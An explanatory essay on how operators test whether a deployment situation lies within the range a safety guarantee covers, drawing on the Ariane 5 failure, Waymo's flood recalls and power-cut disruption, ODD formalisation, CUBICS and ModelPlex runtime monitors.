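# Checking whether a deployment situation falls inside the range a safety guarantee covers

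## What a safety guarantee covers: the example of Ariane 5

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not cause harm, or will cause it at no more than a stated rate, provided certain assumptions hold. Engineers arrive at such claims by proving a theorem about a mathematical model of the system, deriving a statistical bound from data, or testing the system and counting failures. In each case, the operator still has to check whether the assumptions hold where the system will run. This problem arises today with driverless cars, chemical toxicity models and language-model agents. The 1996 launch of the Ariane 5 rocket is an earlier example, in which the problem involved a single number.

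On 4 June 1996 the European launcher Ariane 5 made its first flight, from Kourou in French Guiana, carrying four research satellites. It veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a study for the French computing institute INRIA, Le Lann (1996) estimated the loss at 1.9 billion francs (about 370 million US dollars) and the delay to the programme at a year. The official account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), which nine experts under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions completed that July.

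### The number that overflowed

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby. These units measure the rocket's orientation and movement and send the results to the main computer. Their design, and their software in particular, came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. Part of that software was an alignment function, which uses gravity and the Earth's rotation to work out the unit's orientation while the rocket stands on the pad. Its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that the ground team could restart an interrupted countdown without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it to have the software in common with Ariane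 4.

The alignment function computes horizontal bias, or BH, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. At 36.7 seconds, BH passed that limit in the standby unit. The conversion raised an error and the processor shut down, as its specification required. The active unit, which ran the same software and measured the same motion, failed the same way within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

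The engineers had considered the danger of overflow. They had checked every operation in the unit's software that could cause one and found seven variables at risk. Protection takes up computing time, and the unit's computer had a workload ceiling of 80%, so they protected only four. They left BH and two others unprotected, reasoning that either physics limited each value or there was a large margin of safety. This was true of BH on Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity stays too low during the first 40 seconds of flight for BH to come near the limit. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first and takes a different path, on which horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

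Comparing the argument with the new trajectory would have exposed the mistake, but several decisions kept anyone from doing so. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial unit, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously for conditions such as vibration but never on that trajectory. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights, which were originally meant to include the real units. In 1992 the project decided to use software models in the simulations instead, partly because the units had already been qualified on their own. The source code did not give the reason for leaving BH unprotected. That reason was in a mass of project documents, where the Board thought an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice it. When investigators later ran the unit's software on the actual trajectory, the failure occurred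 again.

### Guarantee, assumption, covered range, membership test

The engineers' argument about BH was a small safety guarantee that the conversion would not overflow. It rested on the assumption that horizontal velocity would stay as low as it does on an Ariane 4 flight. A guarantee's covered range is the set of situations in which its assumptions hold. Flight 501 was outside this range because its horizontal velocity was higher than on an Ariane 4 flight.

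A membership test is any procedure that decides whether a situation, or a stream of situations, lies in the covered range. It can wrongly treat a situation outside the range as inside (false acceptance) or one inside the range as outside (false rejection). Before flight 501 nobody ran a membership test on BH, which had the same effect as running a test that accepts everything.

Engineers have disagreed about what check would have prevented the loss. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called it a "reuse specification error". They wanted the limit on BH written into the code as a precondition, a statement of what must be true before a routine may run. They argued that any competent review team would then have checked the Ariane 5 software against it. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubted this because the partners had left out the flight profile,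 so the supplier's reviewers would have had nothing to compare the limit with. Garlington also noticed that Jézéquel and Meyer's example precondition takes an integer as its input. The error arose in the step that produced the integer, so the precondition would have been checked too late to catch it. Garlington preferred an integrated test with the real unit. Le Lann traced the fault to an earlier failure to ask a flight engineer what range of values BH would take on Ariane 5.

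Garlington and Le Lann seem to be right on the narrow point. Checking whether a new situation falls within a guarantee requires both the written limit and the value that the situation will produce. On Ariane 5, the supplier knew the unit, but the prime contractor knew the flight. Le Lann's *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* similarly observes that only an engineer familiar with the new rocket could have known that the alignment function as a whole was useless after lift-off. The precondition would still have made the limit easier to find, and the Board wanted something close to it, a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device. It also recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements. The remedies in *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, include having equipment makers report how their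 units behave and fail, and having system designers report how they will use those units in flight.

All of this could have been done on paper, because the trajectory was known in advance. Many operators don't know their conditions in advance. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that nobody can check whether an assumption about the environment holds until the environment is fixed, which for software components is often after deployment. They therefore add a run-time monitor, a program that checks conditions while the system is operating. The monitor needs verifying too, because the input and output software that supplies its information may change the format, and an alarm is useful only if it corresponds to a real violation.

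Ariane 5 had a check of this sort, since the processor detected the overflow. The problem was the fallback, which is what a system does when a check fails. Shutting down is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, because a working backup can take over, but it does not help when the backup runs the same software on the same input. The Board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimates.

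### From a model to the real system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a formal account of how a guarantee reaches the real world. They start with four things: a model *m* of the system, the material *x* that engineers used in design (training data, calibration records and so on), the real system *w*, and the environment *e* in which it operates. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and the design material. A theorem prover can establish it without anyone touching the machine. An operational guarantee G is a property of the real system in its environment. An assumption A is a statement about all four together, which must be capable of being true and capable of being false. The three are related as follows:

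(*m*, *x* satisfy Ĝ) and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* satisfy A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* satisfy G)

In the Ariane case, the model was the engineers' reasoning about BH, and the design material was what they knew of Ariane 4 flights. Ĝ remained true, and the real unit was practically unchanged. Only *e* had changed, which made A false. The formula then no longer gives a reason to believe G, but it doesn't imply that G is false, since a system may work well outside its covered range. A design change can also make an assumption unnecessary. On flights 502 and 503, the project switched the alignment function off after lift-off, and both flights succeeded without anyone having to bound BH.

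Li and colleagues then studied how researchers state their assumptions in practice. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time assurance of cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and robots in which software steers a physical process. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and tagged each by subject. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the tags. Among the assumptions, 53.8% of the tags concerned modelling, chiefly the form of the mathematical model and how faithfully it represents the real system. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although many of these machines depend on cameras and other sensors. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even where a network was part of the system. Many safety claims held only from certain starting states, and authors tended to express uncertainty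 as a fixed worst-case bound, which leaves the reader unsure how probable a violation is.

One of the surveyed papers proves that a controller that sometimes loses sensor readings is safe, provided that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive readings are missing. An operator can check whether a deployment meets this condition by counting the missing readings. Operators have no such test when a paper takes good sensing for granted.

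The percentages call for some caution because Li and colleagues assigned the tags by hand. They warn that their broadest tag, "system abstraction", may include assumptions that belonged under sensing or neural networks. Some papers may also have left out assumptions because of page limits. Li and colleagues sampled research papers with explicit guarantees, so the percentages do not show what engineers write down when they deploy a product.

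### Three kinds of covered range

Covered ranges come in three forms, and the form determines what a membership test needs to look at.

Some ranges are written as lists of conditions, such as daylight, no snow, and speed below a given limit. One example is a driverless car's operational design domain, which lists the conditions under which the car is designed to operate. A person or a program can check a situation against each condition on the list. Such checks fail when a condition is vague or when the list omits something that matters.

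Other ranges are sets of inputs or states. The limit on BH is easy to check because the value either lies between −32,768 and 32,767 or does not. Checking is harder when the system cannot observe the quantity directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, treat an assumption as a set of states, laws of motion and sensor models, and build monitors that estimate the probability that the real system lies in it. They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One monitor judged whether the vehicle's state was in the verified set, another judged whether recent observations fitted the verified model, and the two probabilities were multiplied. For the car, the product ranked a safe run above an unsafe one about 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for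 the separate monitors (guessing would give 50%). For the underwater vehicle the gain was smaller, 82% compared with 80% for the better monitor. These results are useful as warnings but fall far short of a definite yes or no. Multiplying the probabilities also presumes that the assumptions do not fail from a common cause, as both of Ariane's units did.

The third form of range is a probability distribution. The guarantee is then a failure rate over cases drawn from that distribution, so no single case can be inside or outside the range. Suppose engineers measure a failure rate of 1% on driving footage that is 90% daytime, with failures in 0.5% of daytime scenes and 5.5% of night scenes. A fleet that does half its driving at night will then fail in 3% of scenes. A check on one scene at a time would accept them all, because the engineers tested both kinds of scene and only the proportions have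 changed. Detecting that change requires looking at many scenes together. Researchers call such a difference between the data behind a guarantee and the data met in use a distribution shift. Programs that flag a single strange image may well be useful, but they only check whether the image belongs to a set of familiar-looking images. Some statistical guarantees need only exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information, which is also a property of a sequence and not of a single case.

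*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a safety guarantee still holds in a new environment. The researchers record how often a camera-based system misjudges its position in one environment and turn the error frequencies into intervals. A program called a model checker then computes the worst case over all values in the intervals, which gives a probability of at least 1 − β that a run is safe. For a new environment, they collect more runs, update a prior belief about the error frequencies there, and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that these frequencies fall within the old intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. They did not use an ordinary significance test because it would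 only detect that the two environments differ, and the guarantee can still hold if the intervals are wide enough to contain the difference. The operator must collect data from the new environment before relying on the guarantee there.

### What a membership test is worth

A short calculation shows how far a test can lower the risk. Let ε be the guaranteed failure rate inside the covered range, and suppose the system acts only on situations that the test accepts. A failure in an accepted situation happens either inside the range or outside it. Inside, failures make up at most a share ε of the situations. Outside there is no guarantee, so the cautious course is to count every accepted situation as a failure. Hence

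P(failure and accepted) ≤ ε · P(inside) + P(outside and accepted)

Take 1,000 situations, 20 of them outside the range, and let ε be 1%. Without a test the system acts on all of them, and the bound is 0.98% + 2% = 2.98%. Now add a test that catches 90% of the situations outside and wrongly rejects 5% of those inside:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 931 | 49 | 980 |
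| Outside the range | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The bound falls to 0.98% + 0.2% = 1.18%. Even a perfect test could not bring it below 0.98%, the failure rate that the guarantee itself allows. The 49 false rejections do not lower the 0.98% either, because the covered situations that the test rejects may not be the ones in which the system would have failed.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real because the base rate, the share of situations that are outside the guarantee's range, is low. If just 2 situations in 1,000 were outside, the same test would raise about 52 alarms, of which fewer than 2 would be real, and the people answering them might well stop paying attention.

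The bound can be too pessimistic, because a system outside its range often doesn't fail. Ruchkin and colleagues ask designers to choose models and assumptions such that a violated assumption usually means a failure, since otherwise the alarms have little to do with danger. The bound can also be too optimistic. The rate ε has to hold for the mix of covered situations that the system actually meets, and the night-driving fleet shows how an average measured in testing may not hold for that mix. The 90% figure has a similar weakness, because engineers can measure it only on out-of-range situations they already know about.

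The bound also leaves out what happens in the 67 rejected situations. If the fallback is a safe stop, they cause delay and expense. If the fallback always ends in disaster, as the double shutdown did on flight 501, they add 67 failures to the 11.8 that the bound allows among accepted situations. The total is then almost 7.9%, well above the 2.98% for a system with no test.

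## Waymo and flooded roads: the operating limits of a driverless car

A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) is the list of conditions in which it is designed to operate. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that also defines its levels of driving automation. The standard's examples are restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and requirements that certain traffic or road features be present or absent. Only a car at level 5, the highest, would have no such limits.

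Another standard, ISO 34503, supplies a vocabulary for writing the list. It sorts the attributes of a driving environment into scenery (road types, junctions, bridges, roadworks), environmental conditions (weather, light, dust or smoke) and dynamic elements (mainly other road users). Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects to the usual name for this vocabulary, "ODD taxonomy", because the attributes describe the world, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes with its sensors and design. Shakeri therefore separates the operational domain, which is all the conditions that roads can present, from the ODD, the subset in which engineers designed a given system to operate safely.

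Shakeri's example is a car that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at less than 60 km/h. Each condition becomes a statement about one attribute, and the specification joins the statements:

Spec = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrians present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The values that the car's sensors measure at the present time and place make up the current operational domain, or COD, for example (motorway, false, 55 km/h). The membership test is then

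COD ∈ ODD ⇔ Spec(COD) = true

When the test fails, the car needs a fallback. ISO 34503 mentions asking a driver to take over and performing a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over. A driverless taxi has no driver, so it depends on the manoeuvre.

The test itself has two weak points. COD consists of measurements, which may be wrong, and Shakeri leaves measurement error to later work. The specification may also omit an attribute. In that case, Shakeri's basic rule, the permissive assumption, lets the system operate at any value of the omitted attribute. The example specification doesn't mention standing water, so a motorway under a metre of water would pass the test. The opposite rule, refusing to drive wherever the specification omits an attribute, would prevent the car from driving at all, because every road has features that nobody wrote down.

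In California, the ODD is also a regulatory document. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the state's Public Utilities Commission concerns an expanded ODD that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025.

### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The filing does not name the city, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* places the accident in San Antonio, Texas, where the water swept the car into a creek.

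Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered every vehicle that could drive without a person and ran the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, 3,791 in total. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since they shared the software. It had already applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet on the day of the accident, and it had no customers to notify because it owned all the vehicles.

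The interim remedy changed what Waymo calls the "approved scope of operation", which appears to be an internal list of operating limits that the company can tighten at will. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car is likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. As Waymo described it, the remedy tried to keep cars away from water but did not correct the defect, which was in how a car reacted to water.

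A final remedy was still in development. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not seem to have filed a final remedy by early December 2026.

The narrower scope failed within a month. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the street had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. The newspaper also described a passenger's taxi that got stuck when its fallback, pulling over for safety, took it into a flooded church car park. Waymo later told the newspaper that one car had needed recovery and that the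 storm had held up "a handful" of others. It halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

When San Francisco flooded on 18 November, the reported trouble was with cars that stopped. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that halted in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A passenger in another car reported spending an hour and a half in it while it pulled over about ten times, with no way to reach support. According to The Machine Record's incident tracker, in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet. It suspended the service at around 11 a.m., after cars had already stalled.

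ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that five days later, the company closed its whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because forecasters expected storms and exceptionally high tides. Waymo was applying the membership test to a forecast, and it ruled out every trip in the region, including trips on streets that would stay dry. City officials were asking residents to avoid nonessential travel, so the closure probably caused only modest disruption that week. It would cause more as a standing policy. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics after the May floods that a pause was right in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather".

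### Missing conditions, missed detections and wrong responses

A car can drive where it shouldn't for three reasons, and Shakeri's notation helps tell them apart. Let *x* be the true conditions on the road and COD the conditions the sensors report.

| Failure | Spec(*x*) | Spec(COD) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | true | true | The list omits something that the car cannot handle |
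| Missed detection | false | true | The list is adequate, but the sensors or data sources miss the condition |
| Wrong response | false | false | The system recognises the condition and drives on |

The check wrongly accepts a situation as in range if the range's definition omits a relevant condition or the system fails to detect one. When the system detects a problem but responds wrongly, the fault is in the fallback, as on Ariane 5, where the processor detected the overflow and then shut down.

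The San Antonio accident was a wrong response, provided that the car's software treated deep water as something to avoid, and the filing's wording suggests that it did. Better sensors would not have helped, because the car had detected the water. It had to decide what to do about water that was only *potentially* too deep. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, that driving into deep water costs *D*, and that stopping costs *S* whether or not the stop was necessary. Stopping is then cheaper on average whenever

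*p* > *S* / *D*

If driving into deep water is 200 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop for any water with more than a 0.5% chance of being too deep. How bad each outcome is depends on the road. Losing control is worse at higher speed, but a stationary car on a fast road may also cause a collision. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its filing, so outsiders can't tell whether the software underestimated the chance that the water was too deep or weighed the outcomes badly.

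Stopping too readily is a false rejection. Traffic Technology Today reported that a Waymo car stalled at water on an Austin street in early May while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty. The water in that lane may have been shallower. In San Francisco, the Oak Street car blocked a passable lane when it stopped during a flood, which shows why *S* is not negligible.

The Atlanta case looks different because the interim remedy had moved the check on whether a car was within its operating limits from the car to the company's weather monitoring, which had to predict where a car might meet a flood. The water arrived before the alert, so the fleet's operators missed this flood, regardless of what the car detected when it reached the water. Weather data also can't reveal every flood. The Atlanta newspaper asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, and Waymo did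 not answer. If the scope of operation has conditions only for weather, it doesn't cover burst mains, and safety then depends on how the car reacts when it reaches the water.

Each kind of failure calls for a different repair. A missing condition has to be added to the list, a missed detection calls for better sensors or data, and a wrong response calls for different driving software. One recall can need more than one of these repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) deals with Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones. The software updates improved recognition of the zones, which addresses missed detections. They also gave the zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they detected a possible zone, which addresses wrong responses. Waymo had withdrawn its cars from freeways in May and began returning them on 25 June.

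### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's service broke down, even though a check of any single junction against the ODD would probably have found nothing wrong. The streets were on Waymo's maps, and Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. A car at a dark traffic signal sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these requests out of caution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company paused the service, directed cars to pull over and park, and brought them back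 to their depots in waves.

The arithmetic of a queue shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute almost nobody waits. At 60 a minute the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each request is as easy to answer as before. (These numbers are invented, because Waymo did not publish its own.)

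Independent reports broadly support Waymo's explanation but describe the effects more bluntly. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported cars freezing mid-ride, and videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo wrote of "response delays" and emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It did not say how many requests there were, how many cars stopped or how long the waits were, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 figure.

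According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the driving system and the remote staff treat each car as independent. An ODD would not cover this problem because it describes the surroundings of one car. The safety of a fleet also depends on how many cars need help at the same time. The power cut resembles the night-driving example in the previous section, where every scene was familiar and only the proportions had changed, but it also made the requests for help arrive together instead of spreading out over weeks.

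Waymo responded by adding regional power cuts as an attribute. It began sending its cars information about them so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should reduce requests for help during the next power cut, but it would do less in another event, such as an earthquake, that caused many cars to send requests for different reasons.

### What the UN regulation asks of manufacturers

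On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first international regulation for fully automated driving. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses and goods vehicles (UNECE, 2026). It doesn't bind Waymo in the United States, which does not belong to the 1958 agreement that gives UN regulations legal effect. The forum drafted a parallel global technical regulation for countries outside that agreement, and the US delegation said it would publish the draft for public comment.

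The regulation requires the manufacturer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The ODD is part of that argument. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers how to describe the system and its ODD, and how the system should perform in ordinary, critical and failure situations. The regulation also has fallback requirements, which delegates were still amending shortly before the vote. At a meeting in March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service.

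According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. At the edge of a car's operating domain, this probably means that the manufacturer has to convince an approval authority that the car recognises deep water, for instance, and responds sensibly.

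A fixed test would have one advantage over a safety case, because a test track with a flooded lane and a 40 mph approach would expose a car that slows and drives in, even if its maker had never thought about floods. But a fixed set of tests covers only the conditions on its list, and manufacturers could tune their cars to it. A safety case can cover conditions that the regulators did not foresee, but only if the manufacturer or an auditor thinks of them. The regulation's requirement for on-board data storage should help after an accident, because investigators need to know what the car detected to tell a missed detection from a wrong response.

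### CUBICS: a degree of belief for each situation

An ODD has a sharp boundary, but performance usually worsens gradually as fog thickens or light fades. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping the list of conditions but replacing the single yes or no with an estimate for each combination of them. Their method works on one component at a time, such as the program that detects pedestrians.

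Engineers first choose a few context dimensions and cross them. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. For each situation, the method counts how often the component succeeded (*r*) and failed (*s*), and turns the counts into an "opinion" with three parts that add up to 1:

belief *b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

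The constant *W*, set to 2 here, keeps uncertainty high until evidence accumulates. The expected probability of success is *E* = *b* + *a*·*u*, where *a* is the probability engineers assume before they have any data, here 0.5.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a standard object detector, YOLOv12, on driving images from the BDD100K collection, and counted how many of the people in the images it found. They divided the images by weather and time of day:

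| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty *u* | Expected success *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The detector found 65% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn and dusk. The uncertainty for that condition is also more than 800 times that of the overall figure. Herd and colleagues would restrict driving in those conditions or collect more data there first. The evidence may be weaker than a sample of 22 suggests, since people in the same image share the same fog and are not independent trials.

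The car can estimate its chance of success even when its situation is uncertain. If it assigns a 70% probability to a clear day and 30% to fog at dawn, its expected success rate is roughly 0.7 × 0.650 + 0.3 × 0.250 = 0.53. A failure would be split in the same proportions, adding 0.7 to the count of failures for clear days and 0.3 to the count for foggy dawns. An operator still has to set a cutoff for the expected success rate, below which the car must slow down or stop.

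Misidentifying the situation is a more serious problem. To test its effect, Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into the foggy and snowy categories. The estimates for bad weather rose, and even a small amount visibly changed the foggy estimate. They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce false confidence, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for rare situations. Moving 1% of the clear-day results (27 people found and 15 missed) into the foggy category doubles its expected success from 0.25 to 0.50 and reduces its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, although the detector is no better in fog. A weather classifier that occasionally labels a clear morning as foggy could therefore make fog look much safer than it is.

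CUBICS also has the problem of the missing condition. It would put images of flooded streets in the rainy categories, where pedestrians in light rain on unflooded streets would outnumber them. Engineers could add dimensions for standing water, burst mains, power cuts and police roadblocks, but each one multiplies the number of situations. Ten yes-or-no dimensions make 1,024 situations. The 24,650 people in the test images would then average 24 per situation, which is about as little evidence as there was for the foggy dawn.

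### Can the list ever be complete?

Critics of the ODD can argue that no finite list of conditions will be complete. Shakeri largely accepts this, citing work which holds that traffic situations are endless and that new kinds of attributes emerge over time. The usual reply is that the list can start incomplete because in-service monitoring will extend it. The UN regulation builds on this idea by requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment.

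Waymo's record supports the reply. Within a day of the San Antonio accident, every car in the fleet was operating under tighter limits. When one human driver learns about a flooded road, other drivers don't all become more cautious. After the power cut, the company also added a condition that its engineers had not thought they needed.

In the same record, each addition tends to address the last accident. Waymo added weather controls after the San Antonio flood, and a month later Atlanta's streets flooded before the weather alerts were issued. Construction zones also caused problems again. In November 2026 California temporarily banned Waymo from freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone and another trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*,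 reported that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall came five months after Waymo began sending its cars back to freeways with improved software for construction zones. A listed condition such as "construction zone" covers many arrangements of cones, signs and people, and a car may handle some but not others.

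Engineers can estimate how incomplete a list is with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and whose idea he credited to Alan Turing. If they have logged *N* events, and *n*₁ of those are the only one of their type, the probability that the next event will be of a new type is about *n*₁/*N*. For example, if 40 of 2,000 logged stops each had a cause that appears only once in the log, roughly 2% of future stops would have a cause not yet on the list. The estimate assumes that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. That assumption fails when a fleet expands into new cities and onto freeways, or when a power cut produces thousands of related events in one afternoon.

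The reply therefore seems strongest for conditions that recur often in similar form and do little harm the first time. It is weak for rare, severe conditions because monitoring can add a condition only after some car has met it, and that car may be carrying passengers, though the one in San Antonio happened to be empty.

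## ModelPlex: checking a real system against the model that was verified

A membership test can check whether the machine still moves as its designers assumed, instead of checking a list of conditions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents such a test for machines with a mathematical proof of safety. The proof covers every run of a model, which combines the control program with equations for the physics. It no longer applies when the real machine departs from the model, for instance because a valve sticks or because the designers left out friction to keep the equations solvable. ModelPlex turns the verified model into monitors that detect such departures while the machine runs.

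### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the water level *x* and sets the flow *f*, which is negative when the tank drains. The level must never exceed a maximum *m*. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*) / ε

The level rises only to *m* even if the largest permitted inflow continues for the full ε seconds. The physics is a single equation, *x*′ = *f*, so the level changes at the rate of the flow. A theorem prover can prove from these statements that the tank never overflows.

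ModelPlex checks at each step whether the model could have produced the change between the last reading and the current one. A monitor that checked whether the level is above *m* would detect the problem only after the tank had overflowed. Checking the proof's invariant, the property that each control cycle preserves, would also be too late, because once the invariant is false, the proof no longer shows that the controller can recover.

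The logic behind the method has two operators. [α]*P* means that *P* holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩*P* means that *P* holds after at least one run. The safety proof uses the first operator and the monitor uses the second. If α is one control cycle, *t* is the time since the cycle began, and a plus sign marks the later reading, the monitor's condition is

⟨α⟩(*x* = *x*⁺ ∧ *f* = *f*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺)

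In words, some run of the model leads from the earlier reading to the later one. A computer can't evaluate this quickly while the tank is filling, because α contains a differential equation and a free choice of flow. The theorem prover simplifies it in advance:

1. It reduces the endlessly repeating control loop to a single cycle, since the monitor can repeat its check every cycle.
2. It replaces the free choice of flow with the recorded flow *f*⁺ and keeps the limits on that choice as a condition.
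3. It solves the differential equation, so that *x*′ = *f* becomes *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺.
4. It drops whatever it can prove in general and keeps the remainder for the monitor to check.

The remainder is plain arithmetic:

−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε ∧ *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ ∧ *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *x*⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds 8 litres and the controller lets in 0.5 litres a second for 2 seconds. The model predicts 9 litres. If the sensor reads 9.4, the equation in the middle fails, and the monitor raises an alarm whether the cause is a leaking valve, a second pipe or rain.

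Each simplification is a step in a proof, so any pair of readings that satisfies the final formula also satisfies the original condition. Engineers who write such formulas by hand easily make mistakes, such as checking that the level is non-negative at only one end of the interval. With the faster of two methods, the prover took 0.3 seconds to generate a monitor for the tank's controller and 23.4 seconds for a ground robot's.

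An exact equation would cause constant false rejections because no real sensor reads exactly 9 litres, so engineers have to put the tolerance into the model before they prove it safe. For the tank, Mitsch and Platzer allowed for sensor error, a slow clock and disturbed flow, and they tightened the controller's limit on inflow to match. Loosening only the monitor afterwards would make it accept behaviour that the proof doesn't cover.

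### Model, controller and prediction monitors

The formula above is a *model monitor*. It compares two successive readings with the whole model, including the physics. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of readings so far has passed, the machine is safe at the latest reading.

A *controller monitor* checks each command after the control software chooses it and before it reaches the valves or brakes. The command passes if the verified controller could have issued it. A theorem guarantees that any command that passes preserves the invariant, so the control software itself doesn't need to be verified. If a command fails, the system can substitute a safe one before anything physical happens.

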